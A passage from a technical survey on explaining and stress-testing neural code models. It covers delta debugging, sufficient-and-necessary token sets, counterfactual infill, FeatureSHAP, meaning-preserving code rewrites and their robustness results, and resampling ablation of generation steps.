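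Three searches on the same `main` method left different parts of the code. Deleting characters left the word `Main`, deleting tokens left the argument `args`, and Perses left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues welcome these results as multiple explanations of one prediction. Because the results differ, no single one shows everything the network could have used.

A further test gives Perses some support. Rabin and colleagues renamed the variables on each list, which does not change what a program does. With the Perses list, code2seq's prediction changed for 38 per cent of the renamed programs, compared with 19 per cent for the other list. The difference was smaller for code2vec, at 18 per cent compared with 15.

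### Does the shortened program still contain the flaw?

Suneja and colleagues used delta debugging to find out whether networks that detect security flaws in C and C++ code base their predictions on the flaws themselves. They shortened each program that a network had correctly classified as flawed, then checked whether the flaw was still there, mainly using Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. They tested the network only on programs that compile, arguing that testing it on random code would be unfair. The search also rejected any cut that introduced a new flaw.

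They summarise the results with a measure called *signal-aware recall*. Ordinary recall is the share of flawed programs that the network detects. The new measure counts a detection only if the shortened program still contains the original flaw:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{signal-aware recall} = \frac{TP'}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of flawed programs the network detects, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $TP'$ is the number of detections that pass the extra check. The table gives the range across three networks, in percent.

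| Programs | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s-bAbI, generated automatically | 95.4–99.7 | 58.4–62.7 |
| Juliet, written to test analysis tools | 98.6–99.9 | 76.0–77.0 |
| Functions from five real projects | 54.9–69.8 | 46.2–60.8 |

The drop from the high 90s to below 60 described in the paper's abstract occurs in only two of the nine combinations, both with s-bAbI. On real code, the networks detected fewer flaws to begin with, and 84 to 87 per cent of their detections passed the check. These rates are partly due to programs that couldn't be shortened at all and so still contained their flaws. For one network, this applied to 13 per cent of detections, all because of compilation failures. Without those cases, its pass rate would be about 82 per cent instead of 84.

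Requiring code to compile also makes the explanations long. The shortened programs kept 54 to 61 per cent of the original on average, and they can contain code that hardly anyone would write. In one example, the original program copies 11 characters into space for 10. The shortened version compiles, but it omits the copying and contains an endless loop, `for (;;)`, and a statement that does nothing, `(data);`.

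If the shortened program no longer contains the flaw, that doesn't prove that the network learned nothing relevant. A network might classify a program as flawed when it has no check on the size of the array, in which case removing the faulty line wouldn't change the prediction. The measure can also score a network too highly, as Suneja and colleagues point out, because an even shorter program without the flaw might have kept the prediction.

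### Sufficient and necessary

Delta debugging finds tokens that are *sufficient* for a prediction. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) argues that the tokens in an explanation should also be *necessary*, meaning that removing them from the full program changes the prediction. It calls the smallest set that passes both tests the wheat, and the rest of the program the chaff.

In their main example, a network called seq-GNN names a method `addItem`. The network predicts the same name from the statement `log("Add item;");` alone, but removing that statement from the full method hardly changes the probabilities. The expression `mItems.add();` also produces the name alone, and when it is removed, the network predicts `retQueue` even though the log statement is still there. The log statement is therefore sufficient only when the rest of the method is absent.

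This behaviour also hinders delta debugging, which works best if adding code to a sufficient set never changes the prediction. At one stage of the search, the method consisted of `size();`, `return;` and `mItems.add(position);`. Cutting any one of `size();`, `return;` or `position` changed the prediction, even though `mItems.add()` remained and is enough by itself, so the search got stuck with irrelevant code in its answer.

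Wang and colleagues test each statement alone, then every pair, and so on until a set passes both tests. In over a million programs, they never needed more than three statements. They then remove parts of those statements, or replace names with words the network doesn't know. The final sets averaged 6 to 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging held to the same two tests. An exhaustive search of 79,208 cases, which took almost three months, never found a smaller set.

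The two tests still can't distinguish some ways that parts of the code work together. If a prediction needs both of two statements, the wheat contains both. If either statement is enough, neither is necessary alone, so the smallest set that passes both tests still contains both statements.

The wheat often doesn't parse. Wang and colleagues didn't require it to, though they explain that one could add a compiler to reject invalid code. For the three networks tested on Java, 49 to 78 per cent of the explanations have just one name in each statement, as in `void init() { init; }`. Java doesn't accept a name alone as a statement.

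Wang and colleagues checked whether such odd inputs had distorted the results by retraining the networks with similar fragments added to the training data. They recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers to judge whether each fragment fitted its label. After retraining, 92.5 to 97.3 per cent of the explanations were exactly the same, compared with 38 to 46 per cent for SIVAND.

This is useful evidence that unfamiliar inputs did not produce most of the wheat. The comparison with SIVAND is less clear, because an input may have several 1-minimal answers, and a slight change in the network can make delta debugging return a different one. The retraining may also have favoured Wang and colleagues' method, because the added fragments came from their search, and training a network to give a fragment the original label makes that fragment sufficient.

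Wang and colleagues also tested integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The top-scoring half of the tokens contained all of the wheat in only 9 to 14 per cent of programs. The two methods define importance differently, so the low overlap doesn't show which one is wrong.

### Filling the gap with a language model

A *masked language model* learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so it can suggest replacements for code. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) used one to explain three classifiers at Facebook. The classifiers read proposed changes to the company's code and predicted, for example, whether a change would make the software slower.

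The method hides a token, uses the language model to generate likely replacements, and runs the classifier on each result. If no replacement changes the prediction, it hides another token as well. When a name occurs several times, the method replaces every occurrence. In one example, changing `genHandle` to `genSimple` made the classifier stop predicting a slowdown, which directs the developer to that call.

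Cito and colleagues wanted the altered code to look natural, but their procedure doesn't run a parser. Even code that parses may not make sense. One participant in their user study noticed that a replacement called a method that didn't exist in that class. As with molecules, the explanation depends on the choice of infill model.

Three software engineers and research scientists judged explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly decided whether the classifier was right in 26 cases. If an explanation made no sense, they took it as a sign that the prediction was wrong. No one judged the predictions without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

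A second test compared infill with deletion on code changes for which experts had already written down their reasons. An explanation had to match the expert's reasons, and the shorter one won if both did. Infill won or tied in 10 of 11 cases and deletion in 2. But Cito and colleagues started with 30 changes and dropped those for which they couldn't find a counterfactual of at most five tokens. Two of them also judged the matches. Infill can therefore work well when it finds a short counterfactual, but the test doesn't show how often that happens.

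### Methods for current code models

The networks in these studies were small, older models that classified, named or described code but did not write programs. The large language models that programmers now use may not behave the same way, for example by relying on one variable name. The same search procedures could be applied to them, but every test would require generating a new answer, and researchers would have to decide when two different programs count as the same prediction.

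*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which avoids the second problem by measuring similarity. It divides the input into parts larger than tokens and estimates a Shapley value for each. It removes different combinations of parts, runs the language model again and measures how similar the new output is to the original. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models. Using larger parts saves a lot of computation, since 8 parts have 256 combinations and 200 tokens have $2^{200}$.

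For code generation, another language model splits the written instructions into phrases and sentences. For code summarisation, where the model describes a Python function in words, a parser separates the function's declaration (its first line) from the top-level statements below it. In both cases, FeatureSHAP deletes the chosen parts without replacing them.

Deleting whole statements usually leaves code that parses, but deleting the declaration often doesn't. Suppose the function is:

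```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

Without the first line, Python can't parse the two statements, because FeatureSHAP also deletes the spaces before the first statement, which leaves the two with different indentation. The declaration alone doesn't parse either, since a function needs a body. For a function with a declaration and seven statements, 121 of the 256 combinations don't parse.

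The declaration's score is hard to interpret because deleting the declaration both removes the function's name and breaks the syntax. In one of the paper's examples, the declaration of `create_instance` received 45.53 per cent of the credit for a summary that began "Creates a new compute instance". The name is probably the main reason. One could check by keeping the declaration but replacing the name with a meaningless one, and by filling an empty body with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Programmers often paste code without its first line, so a current model may handle the broken versions well, but the study doesn't test this. Vitale and colleagues leave syntax-preserving edits to future work.

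The main test of FeatureSHAP added an irrelevant sentence or statement to the input and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. FeatureSHAP should then give the addition a score near zero. With nonsense sentences, its average scores were 0.010 to 0.049 for four models, compared with 0.161 to 0.194 for random scores. The addition could still have scored higher despite the unchanged output, because the Shapley value also covers versions of the input with other parts missing, where the addition could have an effect.

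The test may be too easy, though. In a harder version, Vitale and colleagues took the additions from other examples in the same dataset and also asked GPT-5-mini to guess the scores from the input and output alone. FeatureSHAP had the lower average in five of eight comparisons and GPT-5-mini in the other three, so guessing the scores without testing the model can work almost as well.

They also asked 37 people, nearly half of them doctoral students, to rate six explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Participants judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted parts seemed the most important to them. They couldn't know what the model had relied on, so the ratings mainly measure whether the explanations are convincing.

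Other recent methods leave the program whole. *Protocode* (2025) calculates gradient-based scores for tokens and passes them up the syntax tree, so the explanation refers to units of grammar. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) selects important tokens with methods such as integrated gradients, then matches them to groups of tokens that the model represents in similar ways. The matching can make the explanation easier to read, but integrated gradients still uses impossible inputs along its path.

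*CodeCircuit* (2026) traces contributions inside the network. It replaces some of the network's layers with *transcoders*, which imitate a layer's output using a small number of active features. A single backward pass then estimates how much each feature contributed to the logit of the correct token. The method doesn't alter the prompt, so it can't break the prompt's syntax. But the scores are for an approximation of the network, and they apply to internal features, which someone still has to connect to parts of the code.

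Researchers can also intervene on such internal features directly. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists a method that switches off internal units associated with particular library functions. This makes the model less likely to predict those functions and has smaller effects on other tokens. Switching off a unit again raises the question of which baseline to use, because the rest of the network may never have processed the resulting combination of values. One way to stay within the model's normal behaviour is to change a choice it made while writing and let it continue from there.

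## What do meaning-preserving rewrites reveal about a code model?

Cutting or filling in code usually changes what the program does. A *semantics-preserving transformation*, such as renaming a variable, changes the text but keeps the behaviour the same. The result is still a complete program, so broken syntax can't explain a strange output from the model. The chemical counterpart is writing the same molecule in a different way.

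### The common rewrites

Each of these Python rewrites preserves behaviour only under certain conditions.

| Rewrite | Before | After | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming | `total = sum(xs)` | `v7 = sum(xs)` | Every use of `total` changes too, and nothing else is called `v7` |
| Dead code | `return x` | `unused = 0; return x` | The added code has no effect, and its names are new |
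| Mirrored comparison | `if a < b:` | `if b > a:` | Evaluating `b` before `a` makes no difference |
| Swapped branches | `y = p if x > 0 else q` | `y = q if not x > 0 else p` | The new condition is true exactly when the old one is false |
| `for` to `while` | `for x in xs: print(x)` | `i = 0`, then `while i < len(xs): print(xs[i]); i += 1` | `xs` has a length and numbered positions, and every pass increases `i` |

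Some of these conditions are easy to miss. Writing `x <= 0` as the opposite of `x > 0` fails when `x` is the special value "not a number", because both comparisons are then false. If the body of a `for` loop contains `continue`, which jumps to the next pass, the `while` version can skip the step that increases `i` and run forever. Dead code can break a Python function even though it never runs. If it assigns to the name of a global variable, Python treats that name as local throughout the function, and a line that reads the global value fails.

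Mirroring a comparison can change a program's behaviour when one side calls a function that alters the other side's value. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, discarded every comparison where they couldn't rule this out, which left 9,126 of 9,377.

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, as Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) note in *Auto-SPT*. They therefore check rewrites with unit tests, which can miss a difference on an untested input. They had a language model invent 20 new rewrites and write the software to apply them, then counted how many of 1,000 programs each rewrite changed with the programs still passing their tests. The counts ranged from 11 to 840, so a study should report how many programs a rewrite worked on as well as its effect.

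### What a changed output means

In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) give an example in which code2vec correctly named a Java method `compareTo`. When they renamed the variable `other` to `var0`, the model predicted `getCount`. The method still did the same thing, so the changed prediction shows the model's reliance on the code's form.

Relying on form is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a method multiplies a price by 0.2 and stores the result in a variable called `tax`. If someone renames the variable, a reader can no longer tell that the number is a tax, and `computeTax` is no longer an obvious name for the method. But a model that has to predict what a program returns for a given input shouldn't rely on variable names, because the correct answer can't depend on them.

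A code model that ignores a line altogether will give the same output after any rewrite that preserves the line's meaning, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model uses the line. Testing whether the line's behaviour affects the output also requires an edit that changes that behaviour.

*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where attribution alone would have misled. The language model Phi-2 summarised a method called `belowZero`, which returns true if an account's balance ever becomes negative. SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, gave the condition `if (balance < 0)` much of the credit for the word "negative". But when the condition was missing and the method returned true after the first operation, the summary still said that the method checked for a sum below zero. SHAP now credited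 tokens such as the method's name.

The behaviour-changing edit should resemble the meaning-preserving one as closely as possible. For `if (balance < 0)`, one could compare the equivalent `if (0 > balance)` with `if (0 < balance)`, which changes the meaning. Both edits put the zero first and differ from each other by one character. Suppose the model gives the word "negative" a probability of 0.8 with the original line, 0.7 with the meaning-preserving edit and 0.1 with the behaviour-changing edit. The unfamiliar order lowers the log-probability by only 0.13, while changing the meaning lowers it by a further 1.95. If the probability with the behaviour-changing edit were 0.65 instead, the further fall would be only 0.07, and the condition's meaning would have little effect on the prediction.

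### EMPICA: preserving and changing edits together

Nguyen and colleagues built this comparison into a framework called EMPICA. It uses four edits that preserve the code's behaviour and four that change it, such as negating a condition or replacing `+` with `%`. For each edit, it measures the average similarity between the model's outputs before and after. *Robustness* is this similarity for edits that preserve behaviour, and *sensitivity* is one minus the similarity for edits that change it. A model that captured the code's meaning perfectly should score close to 1 on both.

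The study tested four models, including DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5, each on Java and Python programs it had written for 164 standard problems. The original programs were therefore familiar to the model, though the edited versions may not have been. The study also turned off random sampling, which could otherwise change an output without any edit.

Neither score means much alone. A model that always gives the same output has a robustness of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that answers at random can have nearly the reverse. The useful number is how much more the output changes when the code's behaviour changes than when the behaviour stays the same. The table shows this number, calculated from DeepSeek-Coder's results on Java.

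| Task | Average change, preserving edits | Average change, behaviour-changing edits | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise the code | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Predict the method's name | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Predict the output | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The summaries differ little between the two kinds of edit. In one example, Code Llama still described a function as a test for prime numbers after negated conditions had made it return false for every number from 2 upwards. But the difference may be small partly because the similarity measure compares vectors that represent the summaries, and two sentences that differ only by a "not" can have similar vectors.

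The separate edits show how strongly variable names matter. Renaming variables changed DeepSeek-Coder's predicted name for 66 per cent of the Java programs, compared with 61 per cent for removing a condition, the behaviour-changing edit with the largest effect. Swapping the branches of an `if` statement changed only 20 per cent of the predicted names, while negating a condition changed 55 per cent. Both edits can add the same `!`, so the model seems to respond to more than the extra symbol. The comparison is inexact because only programs with an `else` branch can have their branches swapped.

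Some of EMPICA's edits don't fit their labels well. One removes a variable's definition but keeps the line that uses it, so the Java code doesn't compile. The model may then respond to the error instead of the missing data. Another reorders a function's parameters and is labeled meaning-preserving, although a call such as `f(7, 2)` gives a different result unless its arguments are reordered too. For output prediction, a sensitivity of 1 isn't always the right target, because an edited program can return the same value as the original on a particular test. Checking predictions against the edited program's actual output would avoid this problem.

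### When the correct answer changes with the rewrite

Ahmed and colleagues hid a comparison operator in a program and had a masked language model predict it. They used rewrites that preserve the whole program's behaviour but change the correct operator. For example, suppose a function returns true if `a == b` and false otherwise. Swapping the two branches means the operator must become `!=` for the function to behave the same way. A model that repeats the familiar `==` gets the rewritten version wrong.

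GraphCodeBERT, which was trained on code and its data flow, chose the correct operator for 88.0 per cent of the original programs and 68.3 per cent of those with swapped branches. It was right on both versions in 65.2 per cent of cases, while RoBERTa, which was trained mainly on ordinary text, was right on both in only 1.9 per cent. With mirrored comparisons, GraphCodeBERT was right on both versions in 90.7 per cent of cases, but this test is easier because mirroring `a == b` leaves the operator unchanged.

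Renaming variables lowered the figure only from 65.2 to 64.6 per cent. So a model can rely heavily on names for one task and very little for another. A method's name often reuses words from its variables, whereas the missing operator can be inferred from what each branch does.

The model's internal vectors also reflected meaning to some extent. Ahmed and colleagues compared each program with two versions that had swapped branches, only one of which had its operator corrected to preserve the meaning. The corrected version's vectors were closer to the original's on average, although its text differed more. This result is more favourable than the earlier one, where programs with shuffled lines stayed closer to the original than different correct solutions did, but swapping two branches changes a program much less than writing a new solution.

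Models that write code need the same care. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, divide rewrites of a prompt into two kinds. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a correct continuation and $T$ the rewrite. A *context-free* rewrite leaves the old continuation correct:

$$T(x) + y \ \text{is correct}$$

Replacing a word in a comment with a synonym is an example. A *context-sensitive* rewrite requires the continuation to change as well:

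$$T(x) + T(y) \ \text{is correct, but}\ T(x) + y \ \text{is not}$$

Renaming a variable that the continuation uses is context-sensitive. The same rewrite can be context-free or context-sensitive, depending on where the prompt ends. Renaming a function is context-free if the rest of the function never mentions its name, but context-sensitive if the function calls itself.

Consider the three-line function used earlier:

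```python
def mean(xs):
    total = sum(xs)
    return total / len(xs)
```

The prompt $x$ ends after `return`, and $y$ is `total / len(xs)`. Suppose the model gives `total` a probability of 0.80 and the rest of the line 0.90, so $p(y \mid x)$ is 0.72. Suppose also that when we rename `total` to `v7` in the prompt, the model gives `v7` a probability of 0.60 and `total` 0.01, and the rest of the line still has a probability of 0.90 after either name.

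| Comparison | Probability after renaming | Fall in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old continuation, `total / len(xs)` | 0.009 | 4.38 |
| Renamed continuation, `v7 / len(xs)` | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Most of the fall in the first comparison occurs because the model correctly avoids a variable that no longer exists, so the comparison greatly overstates the name's importance. The fair comparison is between $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $\log p(T(y) \mid T(x))$, and there the renamed line is only slightly less probable than the original.

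Even the fair comparison mixes several effects. A tokenizer may treat `total` as one token but split `v7` into two, so the new name's log-probability would be a sum over two tokens. Averaging per token would not make the two versions comparable, since their lengths differ. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when training models to respond consistently to rewritten code. They label the tokens that a rewrite changed and compare the model's predictions only at the others. In the example, this would mean comparing predictions at `/ len(xs)`, which the renaming left unchanged.

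The new text may also be unusual. Names like `v7` don't describe a variable's purpose, and programmers rarely choose them. With the more familiar `acc`, short for accumulator, the renamed line might have a probability of 0.70, a fall of only 0.03. Renaming `total` to `count` would instead suggest a false meaning. As with the methyl group in toluene, the score depends on the replacement. Trying several names, both natural and meaningless, helps separate the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of unfamiliar text.

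### Robustness results since 2020

Rabin and colleagues tested three networks that predict method names: code2vec, code2seq and GGNN, which represents a program as a graph. They trained each on three datasets and applied six rewrites, including renaming a variable, changing the type of loop and swapping two independent statements. The prediction changed for 26.3 to 72.8 per cent of the rewritten methods, depending on the network, dataset and rewrite. The network had named most of these methods wrongly before the rewrite. The table gives the range for each network, in per cent, separately for methods it had first named correctly and those it had named wrongly.

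| Network | Changed when first right | Changed when first wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| code2vec | 10.5–42.9 | 38.2–76.0 |
| code2seq | 9.2–36.4 | 46.7–62.9 |
| GGNN | 1.9–8.6 | 31.1–62.0 |

So GGNN's correct predictions were fairly stable, and much of the overall instability comes from wrong predictions turning into other wrong predictions. The effects of different rewrites are hard to compare because they apply to different programs. In the largest dataset, adding an unused statement was possible in 370,927 methods, but swapping statements was possible in only 21,956.

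By 2024, Zhang and colleagues had tested models that write code, counting a rewritten prompt as a failure if the completed program didn't pass its tests. Rewriting the code's syntax, such as by renaming variables, lowered the success rate of the CodeGen family of models by 95.0 per cent of its original value. Further training on pairs of original and rewritten programs reduced the drop to 55.0 per cent. How much a model relies on the code's form therefore depends partly on its training.

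In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested how well language models predict a program's output after it is rewritten without changing its meaning. The rewrites were renaming, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, `for`-to-`while` loops and *partial loop unrolling*, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop into separate code after it. The current version of the paper covers nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 from the end of 2025, and reports falls in accuracy of up to 70 percentage points. An earlier version covered six models, and both include SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

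| Rewrite | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | SemCoder, current version | SemCoder, earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| `for` to `while` | 72.4 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 44.0 |
| Mirrored comparisons | 81.0 | 76.0 | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Renamed variables | 98.5 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Swapped branches | 78.3 | 71.4 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Unrolled loops | 29.0 | 29.6 | 15.2 | 48.0 |

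The large falls for unrolled loops probably come mostly from counting programs that could not be unrolled as failures. SemCoder's score dropped from 48.0 to 15.2 between versions of the paper, although both versions report the same percentages of problems that it solved only after each rewrite. Its answers were therefore probably the same, and the counting method changed. If unrolling works on about 30 per cent of the programs and the rest count as failures, a nearly perfect model would score about 30 and SemCoder about 15, which matches the table. This explanation is inferred from the figures, but if it is right, most of the 70-point fall is an artefact.

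Renaming gives better evidence of fragility. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5 per cent after renaming, so nearly all the programs must have had a renamed version. Missing programs therefore can't explain Gemini 3's fall from 100 to 68.1 per cent, though some of its failures could be due to time limits or badly formatted answers. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that the newest models may have trained on the benchmark, which could inflate their scores on the original programs.

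Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In the earlier version, SemCoder's accuracy was almost the same with and without renaming, yet it solved 23.6 per cent of the problems only after renaming. It must also have failed on the renamed versions of many problems it had solved before.

During testing, most of the models get feedback when an answer is wrong and can try again several times, which makes some answers easier to get right. In one example, GraniteCode had to say whether a function returned true or false. It answered "true", was told that this was wrong, and then gave the only other possible answer. Allowing only one attempt per program would make for a cleaner test of reliance on form.

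Hooda and colleagues produce more extreme rewrites by choosing the versions that most confuse *clone detectors*, models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. On a scale where 0 means the same and 1 means different, a detector based on CodeBERT gave the original and rewritten programs an average distance of 0.947, compared with 0.243 for earlier rewrites. This shows how badly the detector can fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary code. Each program may also go through several complicated rewrites in a row, so the result doesn't identify which change confused the detector.

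### From robustness to credit

Most of these studies measure a model's average response to a type of rewrite, whereas an attribution has to identify which name or construct mattered and by how much.

*Causal interpretability* tries to estimate the effect of a particular feature of code while allowing for other causes. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023) presents one such method, docode. A researcher draws a graph of what could affect the model's performance, uses it to work out which effect to estimate, estimates that effect, and then tries to refute the result. For example, a researcher can use docode to study whether bugs in the code lower the model's accuracy. Just comparing buggy with correct programs could mislead if the buggy ones were also longer, since length might be the real cause. The result describes the model's performance over many programs,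 so a programmer can't use it to find out which variable influenced one completion.

For a single program, one can rename one variable at a time and use the aligned comparison. Averaged over $K$ replacement names, the score of a variable is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(T_k(y) \mid T_k(x))$$

where $T_k$ gives the variable its $k$-th new name. In the three-line function, `total` scores 0.16 when the new names are `v7` and `acc`. A construct such as a loop can get a score in the same way, by converting it and leaving the rest of the program alone.

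In their main experiment, Rabin and colleagues rewrote one place at a time, producing about 1.8 million programs with a renamed variable. They reported only averages, but each program tests how much one name mattered in one method. The researchers then renamed several variables together in methods that had at least four. On the largest dataset, code2vec's prediction changed for 45.6 per cent of methods when they renamed a quarter of the variables, and for 57.0 per cent when they renamed three-quarters. Scoring names one at a time can miss those that give the same hint, just as occlusion misses two statements when either one is enough for the prediction.

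## Can a generation step be ablated by resampling it?

The edits in the last three sections changed a finished object or a prompt. We can instead try to score one of the generator's earlier decisions, but deleting that decision from the record and replaying the rest usually fails because later decisions refer to something the deleted one created.

Suppose an atom-by-atom builder starts from carbon 1 and makes diethyl ether in four steps:

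1. Attach carbon 2 to atom 1.
2. Attach oxygen 3 to atom 2.
3. Attach carbon 4 to atom 3.
4. Attach carbon 5 to atom 4.

Without the second step, atom 3 doesn't exist, so the third step can't attach anything to it. Renumbering the atoms would give butane, but then the researcher has decided where the next carbon goes. Code has the same problem. If a model wrote `total = sum(xs)` and then `return total / len(xs)`, deleting the first line leaves `total` undefined.

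### Letting the generator finish again

*Resampling ablation* replaces the step and lets the generator redo everything after it:

1. Keep everything the generator did before the step.
2. Sample a different permitted action, using the generator's own probabilities for the remaining actions.
3. Let the generator finish the object.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for example 100 times.
5. Go back to the original action and let the generator finish from there equally often.
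6. Compare the two sets of finished objects.

The generator could have built every object in the comparison, so they all pass the reachability test. If the generator uses a mask, masking one step at a time biases the completions, which is appropriate here because the deployed system has the same bias.

Let $Y$ be a number measured on the finished object, such as its predicted binding, or 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it doesn't. The score of the action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$ is

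$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_t, a \ne a_t]$$

The fifth step of the procedure is necessary even though one completion with the original action is already on record. That completion also depends on chance in the later steps, so comparing it with the new ones would attribute the effects of that chance to the action.

For example, a builder might choose one of two scaffolds, benzene or pyridine (a ring like benzene but with a nitrogen in place of one carbon), then replace a hydrogen with chlorine or a hydroxyl group (an oxygen with a hydrogen) and stop. Suppose every product passes a solubility test except chlorobenzene.

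| Scaffold | Probability of choosing it | Then chlorine | Then hydroxyl | Share that passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyridine | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Benzene | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the builder chose pyridine, that step scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

It's important to exclude the original action when sampling the alternative. If the builder may choose pyridine again, 96 per cent of the new molecules pass, and the score appears to be only 0.04. In general,

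$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s_t] = \big(1 - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\,\Delta_t$$

so the naive comparison shrinks the scores of the steps the generator was surest about.

The score is an estimate and has a sampling error. For a yes-or-no outcome with $n$ completions in each arm and pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}}$$

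With 100 completions per arm, the standard error is at most about 0.07, so the 95 per cent interval is at most about ±0.14. This sample is large enough to detect the effect of pyridine but not a score of 0.05. Halving the standard error takes four times as many completions.

### Total and direct effects

The 0.4 is a *total effect*, because everything after the scaffold was free to change. Measuring a *direct effect* means changing the scaffold and replaying the later choices from the record. If the builder had added chlorine, replaying that choice on benzene gives chlorobenzene, which fails, so the direct effect is 1. If it had added hydroxyl, both versions pass and the direct effect is 0.

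The total effect depends on how the builder responds to the new scaffold. On benzene it adds hydroxyl more often, which keeps some of the molecules from failing. If it had added chlorine to benzene as often as to pyridine, the total effect would have been 0.7. The total effect describes what the model would have done with a different scaffold, while the direct effect measures what the scaffold contributes to this particular molecule.

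A direct effect exists only if the later choices are still permitted after resampling. Suppose the recorded scaffold was benzene and the builder put chlorine on a particular carbon. If the resampled scaffold is pyridine with its nitrogen in that position, the nitrogen has no hydrogen for chlorine to replace, so the recorded choices can't be replayed.

### Editing the choices of a test generator

Software testers, who often find bugs with randomly generated inputs, have studied this replay problem in detail. Delta debugging shortens such an input by deleting parts of it directly. Hypothesis, a Python testing library, instead shortens the sequence of random choices that produced the input and reruns the generator (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*).

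Their example is a generator of binary trees that reads one bit at a time. A 0 creates a leaf, and a 1 creates a branch whose two subtrees come from the bits that follow. The bug appears when one side of a branch is at least two levels taller than the other. Starting from a tree generated from 25 bits, Hypothesis replaces long stretches of bits with shorter runs of zeros until it reaches 1010100, the smallest sequence that still triggers the bug. Hypothesis doesn't inspect the tree, but each result is a proper tree because the generator builds it from the bits.

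The drawback is that changing one bit can alter the meaning of the bits after it, so replaying those later bits may not replay the same decisions. Changing the third bit of 1010100 to 0 gives a branch with two leaves, and the generator never reads the last four bits. Changing the second bit to 1 makes the generator run out of bits.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction*, try to keep the decisions matched. In their first example, a generator picks letters and writes the resulting word twice, because the program under test rejects the input unless both copies are the same. A bug appears whenever the word contains a "c". If the word is `abc`, deleting a single stretch of the text never gives a shorter valid input that triggers the bug. Their tool, GReduce, removes the choices of "a" and "b" from the record of the generator's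 choices and reruns the generator, which then writes `c` twice.

GReduce removes loop iterations or blocks that run only if a random choice allows them. When a later choice refers to something that was removed, GReduce can *halt* and abandon that removal, *bypass* the problem by removing the later choice too, or *re-align* by making a new random choice from what is available and then returning to the recorded choices. For diethyl ether without its oxygen step, bypassing would drop the carbons that depended on the oxygen, while re-aligning would attach the next carbon somewhere else.

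Ren and colleagues tested this on 10 graphs, 20 deep learning models and 10 JavaScript programs, all of which trigger real bugs. The table gives the average final size as a percentage of the average original size, calculated from their results. Perses is the grammar-based tool that Rabin and colleagues used on code.

| Input | Halt | Bypass | Re-align | Perses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphs | 7.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
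| Deep learning models | 90.6 | 10.4 | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| JavaScript programs | 21.1 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 10.4 |

Steps can depend tightly on one another. In the deep learning models, each operation takes the output of earlier ones, and halting at every broken reference left 91 per cent of the input in place. A strict direct effect would therefore be undefined for many of the steps that generate such a model. Re-aligning nearly always gives a value, but it mixes the direct effect with part of the total effect, so a study that uses it should report how many later choices it had to replace.

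Validity explains much of the advantage over Perses. Only 2.55 per cent of the deep learning models that Perses tried were valid, because the rules for connecting operations go beyond grammar. But a regenerated object is only guaranteed to follow the rules that its generator enforces. The study's JavaScript generator breaks the language's semantic rules in 53.2 per cent of its programs, so rerunning it doesn't guarantee a valid one.

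These tools look for one small input that still triggers the bug, so they don't score individual choices, which attribution requires. Their generators follow hand-written rules with simple random draws, whereas a neural generator's probabilities depend on what it has built so far. If the scaffold changes, replaying a recorded choice can therefore force an action that is permitted but that the network would almost never choose at that point.

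### What happens when researchers resample reasoning

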